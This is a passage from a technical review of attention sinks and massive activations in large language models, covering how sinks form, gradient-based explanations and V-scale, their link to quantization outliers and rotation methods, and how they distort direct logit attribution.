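An attention head multiplies each normalized vector by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The score, or attention logit, that position $t$ gives to position $j$ is $q_t^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$. Softmax exponentiates these scores and divides them by their sum to obtain the attention weights. For a spike token in LLaMA2-7B, the key is approximately

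$$k_s \approx 55.1\,w_a - 32.5\,w_b,$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the key weights that belong to the two affected coordinates, with the gains included. Nothing in this expression depends on the text. Llama models also rotate queries and keys according to their position, but the first token's key gets the same rotation in every text.

Because the key $k_s$ is fixed, the head can learn to produce queries with a large component along it, whatever the current word is. Sun, Canziani and colleagues plotted the queries and keys of two heads. In the head with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens were closer to the spike keys than to the other keys, while in the head without one, they were about equally far from both. A two-dimensional plot of 128-dimensional vectors is weak evidence, but a training experiment also supports this explanation. It compared two models with the same total attention capacity,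 one with 512 heads of dimension 8 and the other with 32 heads of dimension 128. The first had sinks in 11.0% of its heads and the second in 46.0%. Larger heads have more dimensions in which to separate the spike keys from all the others.

Softmax then turns a moderate difference in logits into a large difference in attention. If the sink's logit exceeds those of $n$ other tokens by $\Delta$, its share of the attention is

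$$p_s=\frac{1}{1+n\,e^{-\Delta}}.$$

If a sink's logit is 3 higher than those of 100 other tokens, the sink gets 17% of the attention. If it is 8 higher, the sink gets 97%, and still gets 75% with 1,000 other tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that average logits between ordinary tokens were mostly negative from layer 3 on, whereas logits towards the two spike tokens were slightly positive. Layer 3 is the first to receive the massive activations written in layer 2. Sinks appear wherever the spikes are, including at the first full stop in LLaMA2-7B and the token "2" in one LLaMA2-70B example, so a sink need not be at the start of the text.

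### What the sink returns

The value vector of a spike token is also a linear function of that same nearly constant input. Sun, Chen and colleagues used this to split a head's output $o_t$ at position $t$ into two parts, with $S$ for the set of spike tokens:

$$o_t=\underbrace{\sum_{s\in S}a_{ts}\,v_s}_{\text{spike tokens}}+\underbrace{\sum_{j\notin S}a_{tj}\,v_j}_{\text{other tokens}}.$$

Here $a_{tj}$ is the attention that position $t$ gives to position $j$. For the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." the set $S$ contains "Summer" and the first full stop. The first sum was nearly identical at every position. In tests with four other texts, it was also very similar from text to text in each of layers 3, 15 and 30. It therefore acts like the constant $b$ in a linear layer $Wx+b$, although standard Llama attention has no such parameter. Two other results fit this implicit-bias account of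 massive activations. LLaMA2-7B works normally when researchers fix the massive activations at their averages, and GPT-2 models trained with an explicit attention bias do not develop them.

The constant can also be close to zero. Several groups, including Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, have found that sink tokens tend to have unusually short value vectors. A head that gives nearly all its attention to such a token adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove how short the value has to be. Suppose the sink receives at least $1-\epsilon$ of the attention, the head's output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then

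$$\|v_s\|\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}.$$

For an attention head to output zero, the sink's value vector must be short, because the other tokens have too little weight to cancel a long one. If the sink gets 90% of the attention and the longest value vector among the other tokens has length 10, the sink's value vector can have a length of at most about 1.1.

A sink can produce this near-zero output, which Fesser and colleagues call a no-op, or send the same substantial vector to every position, which they call a broadcast. An attention map alone cannot distinguish the two. Their evidence for both types in trained models comes from image transformers. In the DINOv2 family, some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while others had value vectors of ordinary length and gave all recipients nearly the same update. Replacing a no-op sink's value with zero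 barely changed the final representations, but giving it an ordinary value disrupted them. In Llama models, a broadcast from a spike token would be a larger constant bias. It could carry very little information about the text, because normalization has already removed most of what was particular to the token.

### Why heads use sinks

A head's softmax weights must sum to one, so the head has to attend to something even when no earlier token is relevant to what it does. Attending to an ordinary token would add that token's content to the output. Xiao and colleagues, who named attention sinks in 2023, traced them to the sum-to-one constraint. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) adds, citing later studies, that the surplus weight goes to the first token, which contributes little to the output because its value vector is near zero.

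Xiao and colleagues faced a practical problem with long conversations. To save memory, a model can cache the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, but the model depended on the first few tokens even when their words no longer mattered. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that perplexity rose by orders of magnitude once those tokens dropped out of the cache, and that keeping four of them brought it back down.

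*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves the argument for a task in which a head must produce an output when a trigger token appears and do nothing otherwise. Softmax attention can solve this task only by forming a sink. An attention layer that uses ReLU in place of softmax doesn't need a sink, because it can set all its weights to zero. The theorem covers only this task, but heads in real models behave similarly. The paper reproduces an example from Guo and colleagues (2024), who found a head in LLaMA2-7B that attends to many different tokens in computer code but almost entirely to the first position in Wikipedia-like text. They called such heads active-dormant.

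In circuit analysis, a head with a strong sink may look inactive only because the input lacks the pattern that triggers it. Li tested induction heads, which respond to a repeated passage by attending to what followed the earlier occurrence. On ordinary text, these heads gave most of their attention to the BOS token, so anyone classifying them from that text alone would have called them inactive. Li then gave the models a random sequence followed by an exact copy. The heads stayed on the BOS token during the first occurrence of the sequence, but during the second, between 0.84 and 0.93 of their attention moved to the matching positions. This happened in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B.

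Other accounts give sinks a role in the network as a whole. In one, they limit over-mixing, in which repeated averaging across layers makes the vectors at different positions too similar. A head that attends to a sink mixes in less from other tokens. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) supports the premise by showing that, in most heads of trained language models, tokens became more similar as attention became more uniform. But the residual stream also limits over-mixing, so sinks can be only part of the protection. Li multiplied together the attention matrices of GPT-2 small's 12 layers to estimate how much of the difference between positions would survive. The result was 0.0005 for attention alone and 0.41 when the calculation included a residual path.

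*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes a second theory, in which the middle layers compress context into sink tokens and later layers refine it selectively. This cannot be literally true of a first-token sink, because the causal mask prevents that token from receiving any context. Massive activations can, however, make the middle layers look compressed. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's vector has a length of about 2,970, compared with about 32 for a token whose coordinates have a typical size of 0.5. In a text of 100 tokens, the first would account for about 99% of the total squared length, so the whole set would appear to lie along one direction even if the other 99 vectors were as varied as before.

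Sun, Canziani and colleagues favour a more specific explanation, that sinks let some heads concentrate on nearby words and ignore distant ones. They also found that giving each head a gate computed from the current token's vector reduced the share of heads with sinks from 46.0% to 6.4%, while a gate that did not depend on the input reduced it only to 41.3%. This is good evidence that sinks mainly serve to switch heads off selectively, since they largely disappear when the model has another way to do so.

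### Do massive activations cause sinks?

Shi and colleagues argue that massive activations turn the first token into an attention sink. In Qwen3-4B, sinks consistently appear in the layers after the massive activations arise, and the first token's key then serves as a fixed reference point. When the researchers zeroed the coordinates with the largest normalization gains in the first token's input to attention, the sinks weakened. Zeroing a tenth of the coordinates in a fine-tuned model raised its average score on five benchmarks from 64.43 to 64.91, while zeroing all of them lowered it to 37.89. The loss is much clearer than the gain, so the experiment is better evidence that the model needs this input than that weaker sinks improve it. Li's intervention on Llama-3-8B supports the causal claim more directly, because clamping three coordinates removed the sink.

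However, a sink also appears in the layer where the massive activations arise, and the MLP's output cannot have caused it, because attention runs before the MLP in each layer. Shi and colleagues, who observed this sink, attribute it to a fixed direction that the first token's vector already has. If so, a consistent direction is enough for a sink, and the massive activation makes that direction dominant. This would also explain why scaling up a token's vector is not enough to turn it into a sink.

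Sun, Canziani and colleagues go further and treat the link as a by-product of architecture. They trained 7B models that differed from a standard Llama-style model in one respect:

| Change to the model or training | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra RMSNorm, with input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
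| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so a large value cannot shrink the others. The model with DynamicTanh still used the first token as a sink, in more heads than the standard model did. The model in the last row got no training signal from short contexts. Its largest activation was ten times higher, but far fewer of its heads had sinks.

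These results show that a model can learn sinks without massive activations, but they do not contradict the interventions on finished models. A standard Llama model learned its key weights while massive activations were present, so removing those activations afterwards can also remove the sink. A model trained with DynamicTanh from the start learned some other way to mark the first token.

### The gradient explanation and V-scale

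Neither account explains why the values become so large. Attention receives the same input whether the largest value is 2,557 or 25,570, and a few hundred would be nearly enough. Chen, Lin and Yao looked for the reason in the backward pass, the part of training that works out how each activation should change to reduce the error. If $g_t$ is the gradient at a head's output for position $t$ and $a_{ts}$ is the attention from $t$ to the sink $s$, the gradient at the sink's value vector is

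$$\nabla_{v_s}\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t\ge s}a_{ts}\,g_t.$$

Chen, Lin and Yao call this accumulation of gradient at the sink token a gradient sink. To measure it, they divided the gradient at the first token's normalized attention input by the average over the next 31 positions. Across Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4-9B and their own smaller models, the median ratio was typically between 10 and 100.

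RMSNorm can multiply the length of this gradient by at most the largest gain divided by $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$. For the first token of LLaMA2-7B, which has an RMS of 46.4, that limit is about 1/93 of the limit for a token with an RMS of 0.5. The reduction is of the same order as the excess gradient, although the two figures come from different models. On this view, massive activations regulate gradients. Large vectors also keep a more stable direction during training, according to Peng and colleagues. An update that changes $x$ by $\delta x$ changes the normalized vector by only about $\delta x_\perp/\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, where $\delta x_\perp$ is the part of $\delta x$ at right angles to $x$. The token's key therefore stays stable through many noisy updates.

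If massive activations arise in response to excess gradient, reducing that gradient by other means should make them smaller and leave the sinks in place. Chen, Lin and Yao tested this with V-scale, which rescales every value vector before the head averages them:

$$\hat v=\frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2+C}\,v.$$

Each head learns its own $C$. Long value vectors pass through almost unchanged, while short ones, such as those of sink tokens, shrink and pass back much less gradient. For example, if $\|v\|^2$ is a tenth of $C$, the gradient component perpendicular to $v$ shrinks to 9% of its original size. The change leaves queries and keys as they were, so it does not directly affect where the head attends.

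The researchers trained Llama-style models with and without V-scale on the same data. In the 0.3B-parameter model, V-scale reduced the median gradient ratio from about 40.3 to 5.6. Sinks remained strong and became slightly stronger in several layers, while the first token's residual stream vector and MLP outputs became clearly smaller. A 1B model trained with V-scale also had strong sinks and smaller activations. It performed about as well as the standard model on ordinary benchmarks and was better at retrieving one of several facts from a long text, with 71.6% accuracy compared with 65.0% at 2,048 tokens.

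V-scale also shrinks the sink's value in the forward pass, which could have been the real reason massive activations became smaller. A control run in the 0.3B model therefore left the values unchanged in the forward pass and applied the V-scale rule only to the gradients. Massive activations still became smaller, and substantial sinks remained. This is the strongest evidence that the gradient on the value path helps to drive massive activations during training, but it does not show that the gradient is the only driver. The models had at most a billion parameters, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues' long-context run is hard to reconcile with this account because its activations were ten times larger even though far fewer heads had sinks to concentrate the gradient.

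## Are they the same outliers that make quantization hard?

Massive activations are only some of the outliers that make quantization hard. Outlier features, the coordinates that are moderately large at many tokens, also make it hard, and a remedy for one kind of outlier often does little for the other.

### How one large value spoils the rounding

The most common 8-bit method, which Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, call absmax quantization, stores each number in a set as an integer between −127 and 127:

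$$q_i=\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{127\,x_i}{\max_j |x_j|}\right).$$

The step between neighbouring levels is the largest magnitude divided by 127. If the largest value is 6, the step is 0.047, and a value of 0.2 becomes the integer 4, which stands for 0.19. If the set also contains a value of 2,500, the step grows to 19.7, and every value with a magnitude below 9.8, including the 0.2, rounds to zero. In the LLaMA2-7B layer that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured, this would round more than 99% of the values to zero.

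The example overstates the usual damage, because most of the multiplications take normalized inputs. After normalization, the same spike is about 55 before the norm's gains are applied, so the quantization step is 0.43 and an ordinary coordinate near 1 is still rounded to one of a handful of levels. Larger spikes occur inside the MLP that creates them. In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) measured a hidden value of −499 just before $W_{\text{down}}$ in the second layer of LLaMA-3.2-3B. The next largest value there had a magnitude of 37.

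A simple defence is to give each token its own step size. A massive activation can then reduce precision only for its own token, which carries little other information. When Dettmers and colleagues did this in a 13B model, perplexity improved from 19.08 to 16.49, still above the full-precision model's 12.45. Most of the remaining gap came from coordinates that are large at ordinary tokens too.

### Outlier features

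Dettmers and colleagues follow each coordinate through all of a model's layers. They count it as an outlier feature if its magnitude reaches 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at least 6% of token positions. The thresholds are empirical. Using higher precision for every coordinate that reaches 6.0 was enough to stop the loss of quality, and the two percentages leave exactly one outlier feature in their smallest model (125 million parameters).

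In a 6.7B model, a sequence of 2,048 tokens contained about 150,000 of these large values, all in six coordinates. Zeroing the outlier features cut the average top attention weight from about 40% to 20% and raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%. Zeroing seven random coordinates raised perplexity by 0.1%.

Sun, Chen and colleagues applied this definition to LLaMA2-7B and 13B, and required a coordinate to qualify in more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 outlier features in the 7B model and 25 in the 13B model, none of them in a coordinate with massive activations. The 6% threshold makes this less surprising, because the first token is only 0.02% of a 4,096-token sequence. A coordinate that is large only at that token would have to reach 6.0 at about 245 others to qualify.

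Some models combine the two patterns in one coordinate. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that certain coordinates in GPT-2 Medium stand out at every position, with the most extreme values at the first token. Gemma-2-27B behaves similarly when its input starts with a BOS token. The clean separation found in two LLaMA2 models may therefore not hold in others.

### Which remedies address which kind

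LLM.int8() mainly addresses outlier features. It uses 16-bit precision to multiply any coordinate that contains a value above 6.0 and 8-bit precision for the rest, which brought the 13B model back to a perplexity of 12.45. It would also use 16-bit precision for a coordinate where a massive activation still exceeds 6.0 after normalization.

SmoothQuant and Outlier Suppression+ target outlier features. SmoothQuant divides a coordinate by a constant and multiplies the matching weights by the same constant, which leaves their product unchanged. This works well when the coordinate is large at most tokens, but if it is large at only one token, the division also shrinks the ordinary values at all the other tokens. For massive activations, Raman and colleagues point to OliVe, which quantizes them separately from the other values, and PrefixQuant, which groups the tokens that carry them.

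Raman and colleagues also propose removing massive activations at their source, by overwriting the extreme hidden values just before $W_{\text{down}}$. Replacing these values with zeros raised WikiText perplexity only from 4.355 to 4.371 in LLaMA2-13B and from 5.57 to 6.24 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, whereas Sun, Chen and colleagues observed a collapse when they zeroed massive activations in the residual stream. Raman and colleagues' removal was incomplete, which may explain the difference. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the two largest MLP outputs fell from 328 and −303 to 24.1 and −22.4, which have almost the same ratio. Normalization preserves that ratio, so a smaller spike, perhaps at another token, may have kept the attention sinks working.

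### Why do large values line up with single coordinates?

Attention and MLP blocks read and write the residual stream through full matrices, so a large vector could point in any direction. A random direction would spread its length over all the coordinates, yet both kinds of outlier are concentrated in a few. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those coordinates reached values above 6. As a measure of concentration, they used the kurtosis of each token's vector:

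$$\kappa=\frac{\tfrac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\tfrac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$

The kurtosis of a vector's coordinates is about 3 if the vector points in a random direction and close to $d$, the number of coordinates, if one coordinate dominates. The model's activations had kurtosis far above 3, and rotating them at random reduced it to almost exactly 3.

The first suspected cause of the large values was LayerNorm, which has a separate gain for each coordinate. The researchers replaced it with an RMSNorm that had one gain for the whole vector, but the large values remained. The second was floating-point rounding, which could make it useful to keep large and small values in different coordinates. But rotating all the weights of a trained model hardly changed its loss, so the trained model did not depend on its particular coordinates.

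They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. When every block used the same rotation, kurtosis in the stream was about 3, but the large values reappeared in the coordinates that the blocks used internally. When every read and write had its own rotation, the large values almost disappeared from those coordinates too. Both models performed as well as the original. The concentration is therefore a side effect of training that depends on the layers sharing one set of coordinates.

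The remaining suspect was Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Plain gradient descent moves the weights along the gradient, so rotating the problem simply rotates the path that training takes. Adam instead divides each weight's average gradient $m_i$ by a running estimate of its size:

$$\Delta w_i=-\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $v_i$ a running average of the squared gradient. For a gradient of (10, 0.1), Adam's first step changes both weights by about $\eta$. In coordinates rotated so that the first axis lies along the gradient, the same step would change only one. The choice of coordinates therefore affects what the model learns. Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only provisionally, because they had reached it by elimination and had not trained a model with another optimizer.

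Later work supports the suspicion. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that, in a matrix-fitting problem, a rotation changed Adam's solution by about a third of its size and left gradient descent's solution unchanged to within rounding error. Kaul and colleagues compared optimizers on GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. The models below all used softmax-1, a variant of softmax that lets an attention head give little attention to every token.

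| Optimizer | Normalization gains | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | one | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | one | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | one | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | one | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate | 380.9 | 737.2 | 26.7 |

RMSProp also rescales each weight's gradient separately, but stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does not. The SGD models needed eight times as much training. Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam for this purpose. It rotates each gradient with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's update in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back.

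In the last row, where each coordinate has its own gain, the outliers returned even under OrthoAdam. Elhage and colleagues kept Adam but removed the separate gains, and the outliers remained. Either Adam or separate gains therefore seems to be enough to favour particular coordinates. Raman and colleagues also trace outlier coordinates in Llama models to the gains, though they define outliers differently.

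He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also attribute outliers to an interaction between normalization and the optimizer. In a 125M model, their version of kurtosis fell from 61.4 to 5.1 when they replaced AdamW, a common form of Adam, with SOAP, which applies the same update in rotated coordinates. It fell to 12.0 when they kept AdamW but used a block without the usual normalization layers. They compute kurtosis from each coordinate's RMS over many inputs, so a huge value at one token can raise it as much as moderate values at many tokens. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) finds that Muon, an optimizer that updates each weight matrix as a whole, gives the lowest ratio of largest to median value, but that higher learning rates raise the ratio under every optimizer tested.

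The evidence that Adam is responsible is weaker for massive activations. In Kaul and colleagues' 130M GPT-2-style models with ordinary softmax and a single normalization gain, OrthoAdam reduced average kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 at later tokens, but only from 514.9 to 446.4 at the first token. The first-token spike was still concentrated in very few coordinates, although neither the optimizer nor the normalization gain now favoured any of them. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone changed almost nothing at any position. Adding softmax-1 reduced kurtosis to 4.2 at the first token and 6.9 elsewhere. Some other part of training must therefore help align massive activations with single coordinates, but these experiments do not identify it.

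### What a rotation changes

The rotation that Elhage and colleagues applied to a trained model works for any RMSNorm model, including Llama, once the gains are part of the weights. Write $N(x)=x/\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ for the remaining normalization step and let $R$ be a rotation matrix, so that $R^\top R=I$. A rotation does not change a vector's length, so $\mathrm{RMS}(Rx)=\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ and $N(Rx)=R\,N(x)$. Now multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$ on the left, and every matrix that reads from it by $R^\top$ on the right. With $G$ for the diagonal matrix of gains, a block's first step becomes

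$$(W_{\text{in}}G R^\top)\,N(Rx)=W_{\text{in}}G\,R^\top R\,N(x)=W_{\text{in}}G\,N(x).$$

The block therefore computes what it did before, and its output enters the stream rotated by $R$. If the embeddings and the final logit matrix are rotated to match, the logits are also unchanged. LayerNorm models also require moving the mean subtraction into the neighbouring weights.

*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses this to make quantization easier. Its $R$ is a randomized Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have magnitude $1/\sqrt d$, with varying signs. With further rotations inside the blocks, QuaRot quantizes the weights, activations and cached keys and values of LLaMA2-70B to 4 bits, raising perplexity by at most 0.47. SpinQuant, a later method, learns the rotation instead of drawing it at random.

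For the first token of LLaMA2-7B, the two massive activations, 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, are each spread over 4,096 coordinates, contributing magnitudes of 40.0 and 23.5 to each coordinate. Depending on the signs, these combine to a magnitude of about 63.5 or 16.4 in every coordinate.

Rotation does not necessarily make a token with massive activations easier to quantize. Without rotation, the token's vector has two large values and thousands of negligible ones, so even 4-bit rounding produces an error of only about 2% of the vector's length. After a random non-Hadamard rotation, the vector has 4,096 different values that all matter, and the error grows to about 16%. A Hadamard rotation limits the error because it produces only two main magnitudes.

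Xiang and Zhang (2024), in *DFRot*, found this difference in real models. Both types of rotation reduced the 4-bit error at ordinary tokens about equally. At spike tokens, the general rotation greatly increased the error, while the Hadamard rotation reduced it slightly. The table gives WikiText perplexity with 4-bit weights, activations and cache.

| Model | General rotation | Hadamard rotation | General, spike tokens in 16-bit | Hadamard, spike tokens in 16-bit |
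|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 7.96 | 6.27 | 6.17 | 6.17 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 10.54 | 8.20 | 7.83 | 7.82 |

Keeping the spike tokens in 16-bit removes the gap, even though they are often fewer than one token in a thousand. Xiang and Zhang therefore give these tokens extra weight when fitting the rotation. Rotation mainly helps with outlier features, and massive activations need separate treatment at 4 bits.

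Rotation helps circuit analysis even less. It makes the first token's largest coordinate far smaller, but the length and RMS of the token's vector stay the same. Dot products do not change either, since $(Ru)^\top(Rx)=u^\top x$. Direct logit attribution therefore gives each component the same score, and patching a whole vector has the same effect. The squared errors that SAEs are trained to reduce are also the same for a rotated copy of the data. Filtering out spike tokens can change those errors, as can whitening, which rescales directions by how much they vary.

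Rotation can also hide massive activations. A Hadamard-rotated LLaMA2-7B would have no value above 100 at its first token, and so no massive activations there under the usual definition, but its attention sinks would be exactly as strong. Zeroing coordinates 1415 and 2533 would no longer remove the spike. A researcher would have to remove the corresponding directions, which are columns 1415 and 2533 of $R$.

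## What do they do to direct logit attribution?

At a spike token, direct logit attribution can give two MLP blocks very large scores of opposite sign, although together they contribute almost nothing to the prediction. Most circuit studies read the model's answer at an ordinary final token, where this problem doesn't occur. The attention sink distorts attribution there instead, by adding a nearly constant vector to the output of many heads.

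### How the method assigns scores

The final residual stream vector at a position is a sum $x=\sum_j c_j$ of the token's starting vector and the output of every block. An attention block's output can be split further into its heads. The unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, and $u_y$ is the part of that matrix belonging to output token $y$. In an RMSNorm model with gains $g$,

$$z_y=\frac{u_y^\top(g\odot x)}{s}=\sum_j\frac{w_y^\top c_j}{s}, \qquad w_y=g\odot u_y, \qquad s=\mathrm{RMS}(x).$$

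Multiplying the gains into the unembedding, which gives $w_y$, is known as folding. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, folds the gains of every norm in the LLaMA2 models this way. The score of component $j$ is then

$$A_y(c_j)=\frac{w_y^\top c_j}{s}.$$

In LayerNorm models, the mean subtraction and the bias also fold into neighbouring weights. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the division does not, because the divisor changes with the input. Researchers therefore take $s$ from the full run and use that frozen scale for every component. Some leave it out. In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, for example, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) omit $s$ and treat GPT-2 small's normalization as a linear map.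 With the gains folded in, leaving out $s$ multiplies all the scores at one position by the same factor, but makes scores at different positions hard to compare.

The scores add up exactly to the logit, apart from any bias. But each score only approximates a component's direct effect, which is the change in the logit when that component's output changes and all the others stay the same. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) states that the logits are linear in the layer outputs only while the RMSNorm scale stays constant.

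### Two large scores that cancel

Suppose an early MLP writes +2,500 to one coordinate of a spike token and a late MLP writes −2,450 to the same coordinate. The candidate token's readout weight there, its entry in $w_y$, is 0.01, and the final scale is 2. The scores are

$$\frac{2500\times0.01}{2}=12.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-2450\times0.01}{2}=-12.25.$$

The two MLPs' scores nearly cancel, adding only 0.25 logits in total. But if components were ranked by the absolute size of their scores, each MLP would come far above an attention head that contributes 2 logits by doing something relevant to the task. In LLaMA2-7B, the corresponding blocks are 4 and 62, so adding their scores before ranking would solve most of the problem. In Qwen2.5-14B, four blocks together remove the massive activation, which makes the cancellation harder to spot.

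The readout weight of 0.01 is invented, and real weights may be smaller. Cancedda used a singular value decomposition to rank residual-stream directions by how strongly the unembedding reads them, and called the weakest 5% "dark". In LLaMA2-13B, the vector that the step-up block writes at the first token lies almost entirely in dark directions. But even a readout weight of 0.001 would leave scores of 1.25 and −1.225, which are comparable to the logit differences many circuit studies try to explain. A researcher can check the risk before running the model, because $w_y$ depends only on the model's weights.

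*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) measured this kind of cancellation in a four-layer model. One first-layer head writes a vector, and six of the eight heads in the third layer remove most of it (a median of 91%). When the researchers hid the first-layer head's output from the value inputs of the erasing heads, 91% of it remained in the residual stream after the third layer's attention block, compared with 12% normally. The erasing heads were therefore responding to what the first-layer head had written. The attribution scores for writing and erasing had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first-layer head's apparent contribution. These values were not massive activations, so large scores can cancel in this way at ordinary tokens too.

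### Why a frozen scale misstates removal

Removing a component also changes the scale. If $s_c=\mathrm{RMS}(x-c)$ is the scale without component $c$ and $\rho=s/s_c$, its direct effect relative to removal is

$$D_y(c)=z_y-\frac{w_y^\top(x-c)}{s_c}=\rho\,A_y(c)+(1-\rho)\,z_y.$$

When a component barely changes the scale, $\rho$ is close to 1 and the direct effect is close to the score. But $\rho$ is close to zero for a block that writes a massive activation, so the direct effect hardly depends on the score. In the example, suppose the vector has 4,096 coordinates and all the other components together add 3 logits, so the candidate's logit is 3.25.

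| | Early MLP | Late MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Value written | +2,500 | −2,450 |
| Score with frozen scale | +12.5 | −12.25 |
| Scale without this MLP | 38.3 | 39.1 |
| Logit without this MLP | −0.48 | 0.79 |
| Direct effect | +3.73 | +2.46 |

The late MLP's score of −12.25 has the wrong sign, because removing this MLP lowers the logit by 2.46 instead of raising it. Without the MLP, nothing cancels the +2,500, so the scale increases from 2 to 39 and the contributions of all the other components shrink by a factor of about 20. These direct effects hold the other blocks' outputs fixed. Actually ablating the early MLP would also change the later blocks' outputs.

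Baroni and colleagues measured the gap between attribution score and direct effect for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, using the logit of the correct token on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average absolute difference was 49% of the average size of the direct effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). The gap was zero in a version they had fine-tuned to work with a constant divisor, and 58% in a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept normal LayerNorm.

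The 49% error can't simply be attributed to massive activations, because it combines the first token, the only spike token in GPT-2 small, with the other 511. Baroni and colleagues also used raw logits, so the term $(1-\rho)z_y$ includes any amount shared by all output tokens. A logit difference would remove that amount and might have a smaller error.

Another comparison in GPT-2 small is more reassuring. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studies how the model completes a span of years with an end year later than the start year. It checks its attribution results with path patching, which replaces a component's output only along a chosen path, here the direct path to the logits. For the ten most important neurons in one MLP, the two methods gave essentially the same pattern across years but different magnitudes. But single neurons are a favourable case, because their outputs are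 usually too small to change the LayerNorm scale much.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) treats normalization as the mildest of three sources of error, because all heads at one position share a scale and their ranking stays the same. This is true of the scores, but ranking heads by direct effect can give a different order because each component has its own $\rho$. The other two errors come from later components. Later heads can amplify or cancel what an early head wrote, and a later MLP can turn a vector with no visible link to the answer into one that supports it. In the MLP case, attribution misses the early head's contribution.

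A limited literature search found no measurement of the gap in Llama, Mistral or Qwen. For those models, the argument relies on the algebra and the known sizes of the massive activations. Measuring the gap would take little compute, because the formula for $D_y(c)$ needs only the final vector and each component's output, and a single run provides both. To be useful, the measurement would need to report spike tokens and ordinary tokens separately.

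### The constant at an ordinary final token

A prompt may end on a spike token. This can happen in Mixtral-8x7B with a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of", because "of" can be a spike token, and in LLaMA2-7B with a prompt that ends with its first newline. At most other final tokens, no block writes a massive activation. Instead, attention heads copy a vector to them from the sink.

The earlier split of a head's output into spike tokens $S$ and other tokens carries over to its score. With $W_O$ for the head's output matrix and $a_{ti}$ for its attention weights,

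$$A_y=\frac1s\Big(\sum_{i\in S}a_{ti}\,w_y^\top W_O v_i+\sum_{j\notin S}a_{tj}\,w_y^\top W_O v_j\Big).$$

A spike token's value vector is nearly constant, so the first sum for a single sink is the attention to that sink multiplied by a number $\beta_y$ that depends on the head and the output token but not on the prompt. Sun, Chen and colleagues did not measure how $\beta_y$ affects attribution scores. The effect should be negligible for a no-op sink but could matter for a broadcast.

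Common practices remove this constant only under certain conditions:

- A logit difference between tokens A and B leaves $(\beta_A-\beta_B)\,a_{ts}/s$, which is zero only if the copied vector supports both tokens equally. This is more plausible for two common first names than for "the" and a rare noun.
- Averaging over prompts in which A and B take turns as the correct answer cancels the constant if the attention to the sink and the scale are similar in both halves of the set.
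- Subtracting the score on a second prompt, with the same two candidates, removes the constant only if the head attends to the sink equally in both prompts and the scale is unchanged.

The last condition fails for heads that switch on and off. Suppose $(\beta_A-\beta_B)/s$ is 0.8 and the head gives the sink 95% of its attention on one prompt and 10% on the other. The constant then contributes 0.76 logits on the first prompt and 0.08 on the second. The difference of 0.68 is a real change in the output, but it is not evidence that the head moved information about A or B. Induction heads shift their attention away from the sink like this when a passage repeats.

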